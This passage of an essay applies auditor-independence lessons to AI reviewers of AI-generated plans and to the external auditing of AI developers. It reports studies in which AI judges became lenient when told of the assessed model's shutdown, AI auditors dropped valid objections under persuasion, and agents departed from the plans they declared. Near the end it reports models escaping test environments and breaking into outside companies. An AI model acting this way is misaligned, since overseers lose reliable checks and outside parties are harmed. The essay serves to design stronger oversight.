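Human auditors know that a warning can cause a struggling client to fail. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges respond to the consequences of their verdicts. Three judges decided whether 1,520 answers from AI models were safe. In some runs, the instructions added that low scores would lead to the assessed model being retrained or permanently shut down, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

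All three additions made the judges more lenient, by about three percentage points on average. In the largest shift, one judge flagged 33.1% of borderline harmful answers under neutral instructions, but only 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to wide release. A careful judge should have become stricter in that case. The researchers suggest that training may have taught models to avoid conflict when the stakes seem high.

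The evidence is uneven. On one of the two main sets of answers, one judge hardly changed and was sometimes slightly stricter. The researchers also counted comparisons with no change as lenient, though most comparisons still point towards leniency when those are excluded. Some of the shift was an improvement, because the judges stopped flagging some harmless answers. All three judges were openly available models from earlier generations.

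One of the judges wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. A keyword search of 4,560 of these explanations found no mention of the consequences. Such a search can miss unusual wording, but this result and the audit experiment suggest that a user can't rely on a model's explanation to reveal what influenced it.

### Letting the preparer reply

In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, published on the blog Strange Loop Canon, Rohit Krishnan tested whether an AI system can persuade its auditor to agree with it. One model made a decision and submitted its evidence, and a second model audited the decision. The 150 cases involved purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and the disclosure of an AI model's weaknesses. In every case, the evidence fell slightly short of what the policy required.

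The auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases when the first model could not reply. When that model could reply, the auditor dropped a correct objection in about 12% of the cases, even though the reply contained no new evidence. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and stick to the evidence cut this to 4%.

In a typical failure, the auditor noticed that a model performed poorly for one group of customers and that nothing in the file resolved the problem. The other AI in the discussion agreed but proposed approval with a disclosure and further testing, and the auditor accepted. David Duncan did much the same at Andersen when he settled for board approval of Fastow's partnership.

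This is a small test. If the true rate of false approvals were 12% with or without a reply, an auditor would still make no false approvals in 25 cases about 4% of the time. Krishnan also made all the cases deficient, so a reply could only make the result worse. In real reviews, a reply sometimes corrects the reviewer's misunderstanding.

A larger experiment on scientific peer review had a similar result. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1, review 100 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Each model then received a reply to its criticisms that was confident but contained no new evidence. Gemini raised its scores by an average of 0.42 points out of 10, and GPT by 0.65. Scores rose for more than 80% of the papers and fell for none.

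Human reviewers at the same conference are harder to sway. After authors replied in 2024 and 2025, 75% to 81% of scores stayed the same, 17% to 23% rose and about 1% fell, according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026). Those authors could offer real evidence, and *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that replies with evidence were more likely to raise a score than vague defences. The comparison somewhat overstates how much harder humans are to sway, because a busy reviewer can ignore a reply, while the models had to score the paper again.

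Higher scores alone don't prove that the reviews got worse. *ReviewerToo* (2025) comes closer to showing that, because its AI reviewers performed worse after rounds of replies. But speaking up doesn't always help the assessed party. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), which used models as jurors, a statement from the accused sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

### Judging a plan by its annotations

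Even a preparer with no right of reply can influence the reviewer, because it writes the annotations that the reviewer reads first. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) compared two AI agents that completed nearly the same share of their tasks. One described its work in confident, favourable terms, and two AI judges overestimated its success rate by 20 and 23 percentage points.

Honest annotations can lower a plan's score. When Wang and colleagues rewrote the claims in scientific papers more cautiously, the scores fell by an average of 0.39 points, although the results were the same. Bolder wording did not raise them. If plan reviewers behave the same way, a preparer that admits doubt about an assumption will get a worse review than one that leaves it out. The user would then lose the information the annotations were supposed to provide.

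A paper's origin mattered too. The referees added an average of 0.25 points when they read that it came from a leading laboratory and took off 0.72 when they read that it came from a lesser-known institution. An AI reviewer that earns no fee might similarly trust a plan more because a well-known model wrote it.

A reviewer depends less on the preparer's account when it has something to check that account against. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) tested four AI judges on answers that the researchers knew to be right or wrong. Without seeing the correct answer, the judges gave right answers an average of 3.91 out of 5 and wrong ones 2.32. When they could see it, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, so the gap more than doubled, from 1.59 to 3.30 points.

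Guerra and colleagues also showed six judges a discussion of the question before they rated an answer. The discussion changed the ratings of identical answers, but in opposite directions for different judges. For one judge, a discussion in which everyone was right raised the ratings and one in which everyone was wrong lowered them. For four others, the effect tended to be the reverse. A user who shows reviewers the planners' discussion therefore can't assume that it will make them all more lenient, and can't correct for its effect by adjusting every reviewer's ratings in the same way.

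A reviewer rarely has a correct answer to compare a plan against, and many of the plan's claims are about the future. But some of its assumptions are easy to check. In the database example, a reviewer with access to the maintenance schedule could find out whether the old system can be offline for two hours.

### Which human mechanisms have a counterpart?

Of the pressures that bias human assessors, money has the weakest counterpart in an AI reviewer. In the audit experiment, hints of a promotion or a job made the models more guarded, and most of them resisted the client. That resistance may depend on the role being clear, since any model that has learned about auditing has probably learned to be wary of a client's finance chief. The models did give way to colleagues, and a plan written by another AI system may look more like a colleague's work than a client's.

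Attachment to one's own work, deference to colleagues and dependence on the preparer's evidence all have close counterparts in AI reviewers. In people, the first two often accompany a motive such as pride or fear for a career. A model can behave the same way without the motive, so a reform that changes only rewards may not change the behaviour.

Rating shopping can work even if the reviewer has no motive to be lenient. A model's ratings vary from one run to the next, which is why Chae and colleagues had each judge score every selection three times. Suppose an AI reviewer wrongly approves a certain bad plan 5% of the time. If the preparer can submit the plan three times and use the best verdict, the chance of approval rises to about 14% if the errors are independent. The increase is smaller if the runs share errors, as they probably do. A preparer that can also rewrite its annotations after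 each rejection may do better than one that resubmits the same plan.

The company that develops an AI reviewer could bring back rating catering. The developer earns a fee even though the model doesn't, and a customer who wants plans approved quickly may prefer a reviewer that rejects few of them. The developer would then have a reason to loosen the reviewer's standard, much as S&P loosened its own when Moody's allowed more of a deal to be rated AAA. These experiments can't show whether that happens, because the researchers chose the reviewers themselves.

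## Which separations carry over to the review of AI plans?

Take again the company that wants to move its customer records to a new database. Its AI planner proposes to switch off the old database early on a Sunday morning, copy the records and switch on the new one. It attaches these annotations:

| Annotation | What the planner declares |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The old database can be offline from 1 a.m. to 3 a.m. |
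| Expected downtime | 95 minutes, to copy 1.2 terabytes at 210 megabytes a second |
| Expected effect | No lost records |
| Main risk | The copy fails, and the old database has to come back on |
| Budget | $3,000 of computing, and an administrator's password |

The plan's copying speed comes from a test on a faster machine. The company's own server copies only 150 megabytes a second, so the copy would take 2 hours and 13 minutes, and customers would still be locked out at 3 a.m. An AI reviewer should catch this error before a manager approves the plan.

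### Who holds the four powers over the reviewer?

All four powers over a human checker have a counterpart here, although training takes the place of a fee.

| Power | Who may hold it | What finance suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | The planner, if it can call a reviewer whenever it likes | Somebody else assigns the reviewer, and the manager sees every verdict |
| Rewarding | Whoever trains or adjusts the reviewer | Reward accuracy, as measured by independent repeats |
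| Dismissing | The team that wants its plans approved | Somebody outside that team decides |
| Supplying evidence | The planner | The reviewer collects the important facts itself |

A planner can shop for a verdict without intending to cheat. If it is told to revise its plan until a reviewer approves it, it will keep submitting versions until one passes, either because the plan improved or because the reviewer made a mistake. Software outside the planner's control can prevent this by sending each version for review only once and showing the manager every verdict, including rejections.

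Unlike Gujarat's auditors, an AI reviewer doesn't need to win future contracts, so assigning one mainly prevents the assessed party from shopping for a lenient reviewer. Choosing the reviewer by lottery adds little if all the candidates are copies of the same model.

Dismissal can make reviews lenient even if no reviewer cares about being replaced. Suppose the company tries three reviewers, which reject 5%, 10% and 20% of plans, and the engineers keep the one that causes the fewest complaints. That will probably be the one that rejects 5%, whether or not the other two were right to reject more. Enron got rid of Carl Bass by complaining about him, and engineers could likewise get rid of a strict AI reviewer while honestly believing that it was too fussy. Training on users' ratings could have a similar effect, because people whose plans fail are likely to rate the reviewer poorly. So the people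 whose deadlines depend on approvals shouldn't decide which reviewer stays. That decision should depend on how often each reviewer's rejections were right.

### Reviewing before reading the planner's case

The easiest separation is to review the plan in a new conversation, which removed most of the bias in the coding experiments by Khullar and colleagues. A company can give an AI reviewer a blank history every time, whereas a human auditor can't forget ten years with a client. The company can also remove the name of the model that wrote the plan.

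The order in which the reviewer sees the facts may matter too. Appraisers who knew the agreed price of a house tended to arrive at that price. The company's software could therefore start by giving the reviewer the size of the database and the server's records, and asking it to estimate the downtime. The reviewer would see the planner's estimate of 95 minutes only after working out its own, 133 minutes, and somebody would then have to explain the difference. Nobody has yet tested this order on AI plans, but it would take little effort to try.

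A reviewer that starts with a blank history also misses things it should know. For example, the planner may have rejected a slower copying method because it had damaged records in an earlier trial. The reviewer should get the log of that trial, but it doesn't need the conversation in which the planner defended its decision.

### Evidence that the reviewer collects itself

The planner made a common kind of mistake about copying speed. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 numbers from 18 research papers written by AI agents and tried to trace each one to the agent's files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run.

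A simple search therefore rarely catches a misattributed number. A reviewer that looks for "210" in the planner's files will find it, but must also find out which machine produced it. In the research papers, a check of whether a number appeared anywhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed ones.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program, with no language model in it, that also tests whether the text around a number matches its source. Human readers could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it certified, but it certified only about a quarter of all the numbers. An AI verifier with the same files confirmed more of the sound numbers but also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. The program and the verifier work best together. Most of the numbers the program couldn't certify were traceable, so a failed check is a reason to look further rather than proof of an error.

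For the migration, the reviewer needs to read the server's own logs, the maintenance calendar and a count of the records. It doesn't need to be able to change any of them or see customers' names. The logs must exist, and the planner must not be able to edit them. In AI research, such records are often not public. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 AI research systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random starting values or step-by-step records that an outsider needs to reproduce a run.

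### An objection that only new evidence can remove

Suppose the reviewer objects that the company's server copies at 150 megabytes a second. The planner replies that its estimate was cautious, that the old database can always be switched back on, and that it will add monitoring. The reply doesn't address the speed, though it sounds like a reasonable compromise. Replies like this sometimes persuaded the AI auditors in Rohit Krishnan's experiment to drop correct objections, even after a reminder to stick to the evidence.

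Under a firmer rule, argument alone cannot close an objection. The software keeps it open until the file contains a new record, such as the log of a full rehearsal on the company's server. A fresh reviewer that has not read the planner's arguments then judges whether the record resolves the objection. Without that second step, the planner could clear any objection by attaching an irrelevant record.

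Under this rule, a reviewer's mistaken objection could block a good plan for weeks. The obvious protection is to make the reviewer document its objection. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) tested a rule of this kind. Each task had seven options, and the right one was the option with the best total result among those that met a fixed requirement. A reviewer saw a proposal and recommended an option. Ali then applied two rules to the same reviews. The first always replaced the proposal with the reviewer's recommendation. The second did so only if the reviewer correctly showed that the proposal broke the requirement and that the replacement met it.

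On 96 policy tasks where the proposal was already right, unrestricted review replaced 85 of the proposals with worse ones. This happened with both models that Ali tested. The documentation rule prevented all of these errors, and the reviewers still repaired as many proposals that broke the requirement as they did without the rule.

The rule worked poorly when a proposal met the requirement but was not the best option. On a separate set of tasks about choosing public projects, unrestricted review found the best option in such cases 51 percentage points more often with one model and 88 points more often with the other. A company can allow for this by separating limits from preferences. The two-hour window is a limit, so a documented objection about it should block the migration. If the reviewer knows a cheaper way to copy the records, it can tell the manager, but it shouldn't rewrite the plan,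 because it would then be checking its own work in the next round.

Both models were small. The original format also always asked the reviewer for a recommendation, which may have encouraged needless changes, so Ali ran another test that gave the reviewer explicit options to keep, replace or escalate the proposal. One model kept all 48 correct proposals, but it also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the requirement. The other still replaced every correct proposal. Neither model escalated a case, so a company can't count on a reviewer to ask for help and should decide in advance which plans go to a person.

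### Backchecks without fear

Suppose a second reviewer independently repeats a random 20% of reviews, and the first reviewer has wrongly approved ten plans. The chance that the sample misses all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. If the second reviewer always finds the fault in a sampled plan, the chance of catching at least one is about 0.89.

| Wrong approvals that a repeat would recognize | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
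|---|---|
| All | 89% |
| Four in five | 83% |
| One in four | 40% |
| None, because both reviewers make the same mistakes | 0% |

The threat of a backcheck could make Gujarat's auditors more careful, but there is no good reason to expect this from an AI reviewer. When Gupta and colleagues warned AI judges about consequences, the judges became, if anything, more lenient. Backchecking an AI reviewer is useful only for the information it gives the company, and only if somebody then fixes or replaces the reviewer. It also comes too late for a migration that has already gone wrong, so plans that are hard to reverse need a second review before they start.

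A 20% sample is good for detecting a problem but poor for measuring its size. If the reviewer approves 500 plans a year and ten are faulty, a sample of 100 will contain about two of the faulty ones. Two in 100 is consistent with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%, which is too wide a range to help the company choose between two decent reviewers.

The company can test an AI reviewer in a way that no audit regulator can test an auditor. It can take a few hundred old plans, plant a fault in half of them, and run the reviewer on all of them overnight. It can repeat the test on every candidate reviewer as often as it likes. The planted faults have to resemble real ones, and the test has to reproduce the real setting, since a model can judge other systems' code well and then be lenient with its own.

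### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of faulty plans. If their errors are independent, both miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If their errors are identical, both miss the same 20%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is 4% plus 16% times the correlation between their errors, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 12%.

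A company might run two copies of one model and label one the security reviewer and the other the operations reviewer. The labels can direct each copy to a different part of the plan, which helps if a single reviewer would have overlooked something, but they don't give either copy knowledge that the model lacks. Suppose a plan's new database treats "José" and "Jose" as the same name and rejects one as a duplicate. If the model doesn't know this, neither copy will notice the problem.

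The analogy with auditors is weakest when one copy of a model reviews another copy's plan. Rules that require a company to change audit partners are based on the assumption that the new partner will think differently from the old one, but two copies of a model can think the same way even when they have separate conversations, job titles and instructions.

There is little direct evidence on how often AI reviewers share errors. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) studied 48 AI-written reports on forecasts of Singapore's electricity demand. It compared two procedures for choosing a final answer, where a procedure means either keeping the original answer or using the answer of a reviewer who has read the original. The two procedures agreed on 43 of the 48 reports, but each was right on only eight, so both were wrong on at least 38. A manager who took agreement as confirmation would usually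 have accepted a wrong answer.

This doesn't establish the rate for plan reviews, because the sample is small, the task was evidently very hard for these models, and a reviewer that reads the original answer first may copy it. A company can measure its own rate by planting faults in plans. If two reviewers each miss 10 of 50 faulty plans, they would have about two misses in common if their errors were independent and all ten if their errors were identical.

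Using models from different developers may reduce the overlap, though they learn from much of the same text. A different kind of check is safer, such as a short script that counts the customer records before and after a rehearsal. It would find the missing José even if no model had flagged the problem.

Adding a second reviewer can also block more sound plans. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of sound plans and a plan needs both approvals, up to 20% of sound plans will be rejected, or 19% if the errors are independent. Reviewers that make different mistakes catch more faults together than reviewers that make the same ones, but they also reject more sound plans.

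### Choosing a reviewer by what it changes

Bui and Mai found a case where testing reviewers' own knowledge, as a company might reasonably do, would not have helped it choose between them. Two models each answered 803 of the same 1,000 questions correctly on their own. Both then reviewed a third model's answers, 786 of which were right.

| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right answers after review |
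|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93 | 66 | 813 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 122 | 762 |

Using Haiku as the reviewer gave a worse result than no review. Haiku had corrected slightly more errors, so anyone testing only with faulty answers would have picked the wrong model. A company's test therefore needs sound plans as well as faulty ones.

Bui and Mai also tried choosing reviewers by their results after review instead of by their scores alone. This raised accuracy by an average of 2.94 percentage points on new questions of the same kind, but made no difference on a set of numerical reports. These were questions with one right answer. A reviewer that can only approve or reject a plan can't make it worse in quite the same way, but it can still block a good one.

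### What happens after approval

An AI system may depart from its approved plan within minutes, whereas a bond's terms stay the same even though its rating can go out of date. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models declare a plan and then carry it out, on tasks such as repairing software and using websites. On three of the four sets of tasks, the models completed their declared steps in order in only 12% to 45% of runs, even with extra steps allowed in between. They followed longer plans less reliably.

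The manager approved a particular plan and the review covered only that plan, so any departure from it is unreviewed, even if it is a sensible response to a failed step. When Oota and colleagues used software that enforced the declared type of plan, success rose from 36% to 44% on software repairs and from 48% to 92% on tasks in a simulated household. Enforcement may not explain the whole gain, because the method that worked best on the household tasks tries several plans and keeps the best result.

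The company can turn the planner's annotations into conditions for stopping. To finish within two hours, the copy has to be half done by 2 a.m. At 150 megabytes a second it would be only 45% done by then, so the software would switch the old database back on. The customers would lose an hour of service, but the company would keep its records, even though the planner, the reviewer and the manager had all missed the fault. Any larger change to the plan should go back for a new review.

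### When one developer supplies both models

The company can make all these separations itself. But it may buy the planner and the reviewer from the same AI developer, which decides how strict the reviewer is and knows more about both models' faults than any customer. The company can buy its reviewer from another developer, much as an investor can subscribe to a second rating, but it still can't tell whether either developer tested its models properly, because the developers hold the evidence.

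In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Andrew Freedman and Gillian Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that no independent institution would have discovered these incidents if the companies had kept quiet. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion itself, but the Anthropic incidents had gone undetected.

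As a remedy, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that outside auditors get deep access to a leading developer's unpublished information and examine the whole organization instead of one model at a time. It has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this.

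Assessors currently work under contracts they negotiate with the developer, and they need its goodwill to get access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this may pressure them to soften their findings. They want standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a body like the PCAOB to oversee the auditors. They list other possible payers, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry, but recommend none of them yet because there is so little evidence. Several authors work at organizations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more demand for audits.

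### Licensed verifiers

*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats in July, would turn part of this idea into American law. It would require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, to retain an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge at least every six months whether the developer was keeping catastrophic risks acceptably low.

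The developer would choose its verifier from those with a license. The section on verification doesn't set a minimum term, so a developer could presumably replace a strict verifier with a milder one unless later regulations prevented it. A separate yearly audit would check whether the developer followed its own safety rules, and the developer could not make that auditor's pay depend on the result. Like up-front fees for rating agencies, this restriction on pay would still leave the auditor hoping to be hired again.

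The bill is stronger on evidence. Developers would have to give verifiers unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and verifiers would have to report any important limits on what they could examine. Each report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to negotiate over a draft. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that verification would still start too late unless developers also have to keep records as events happen, because auditors who arrive months later can examine only what was saved.

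The government could also order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This is close to a backcheck, and no such power existed over the rating agencies before 2008. But using it is optional, and the bill doesn't require a different verifier to do the repeat. Gujarat adopted random assignment but never started its backchecks, so giving officials the power to order a repeat doesn't ensure that they will.

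Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that this arrangement repeats the mistake of the rating agencies, because verifiers who compete for developers' business will compete to be lenient. Fathom, which Freedman runs and which promotes licensed verifiers, answers that the government can revoke a verifier's license if its work is poor. Weil replies that officials would need deep expertise to recognize poor work, and that if they had it, there would be less reason to use private verifiers.

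Revocation would also depend on failures being discovered. Catastrophes are even rarer than bond defaults, so a careless verifier could keep a clean record for many years. Incidents such as the one at Hugging Face are more common and could serve as warnings, if the verifier or somebody else finds out about them.

The bill would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, except in cases of willful misconduct. After the Dodd-Frank Act made it easier to sue rating agencies, their ratings became harsher but no more accurate, so removing the threat of lawsuits may do less harm than it seems. Verifiers would still have reason to be careful, but mainly to protect their license and reputation.

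### Insurers with their own money at stake

Weil would instead require AI developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers verify them. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. An insurer that charges $5 million a year for this cover loses an average of $15 million a year, so it has good reason to find out the true risk. It can hire the same experts as a verifier would and insist on better security before it renews the policy. Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers backed in 1894 because they were paying for fires caused by badly made electrical equipment.

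The developer would still choose and pay its insurer, but the insurer would pay when it is wrong. An insurer may still win a client with a low price and face the claims years later, perhaps after the managers who set the price have collected their bonuses. AIG had its own money at stake when it guaranteed mortgage securities before 2008, and it still needed a government rescue. Weil accepts that bearing the risk is not enough, and wants insurers to hold enough capital to cover what they insure.

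Insurance works worst for the largest disasters. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of $1 trillion in damage, and the insurer has $10 billion. The average loss to society is $1 billion a year, but the insurer can lose no more than it has, so its own average loss is $10 million. It therefore has a financial reason to care about only 1% of the risk. Weil acknowledges this and proposes public oversight for the most extreme risks, with developers sharing the cost of any disaster that one of them causes. He also argues that small and large risks call for largely the same precautions, since better containment of a model prevents both small breaches and large ones.

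### Could somebody else assign the assessor?

Neither proposal takes the choice of assessor away from the developer. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes a proposal that could, under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, would decide whether a model is safe to release. This resembles the inspection of auditors, and the evidence for that is fairly good. The difficulty is CAISI's limited capacity. Brundage and colleagues reported in January that it had far less staff and funding than Britain's AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

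The government could also license private verifiers and then assign them to developers, as the Senate wanted to do with rating agencies in 2010. Developers would keep paying, ideally through a common fund, but verifiers would not have to compete for their business. However, the pool of assessors is small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, and most assessors specialize in one kind of risk. Random assignment could easily send an expert on deception to assess a model's virology capabilities. The government could hold a separate draw for each specialty, or let the assigned verifier hire specialists, which the FRONTIER Act already allows.

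An assigned assessor would also need tests that work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. With a poor test, even an independent assessor could miss a dangerous model.

### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was introduced on July 23 and referred to two House committees the same day. OpenAI backs it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, released a revised version in November that adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that improve themselves, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines*.

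It now competes with the MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and with a draft called the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. This Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers.

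Connecticut has gone further than Congress. In the spring, its legislature passed a broad AI law by 32 votes to 4 in the Senate and 131 to 17 in the House, according to The Framework (2026). The law sets up a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers. A company with a verifier's certificate would have an advantage in court but not full protection from lawsuits, Weil explains. Companies therefore have a reason to seek a certificate, and to choose whichever is easiest to get. In California, a bill that would have given certified developers a stronger legal shield failed this year, but new proposals in November include independent monitors inside AI companies.

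The White House may act before any of them. In October it set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to assess AI's risks and opportunities (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By December 4 the task force had given leading developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. If the developers choose and pay those auditors themselves, the first audits will follow the same issuer-pays arrangement as bond ratings.
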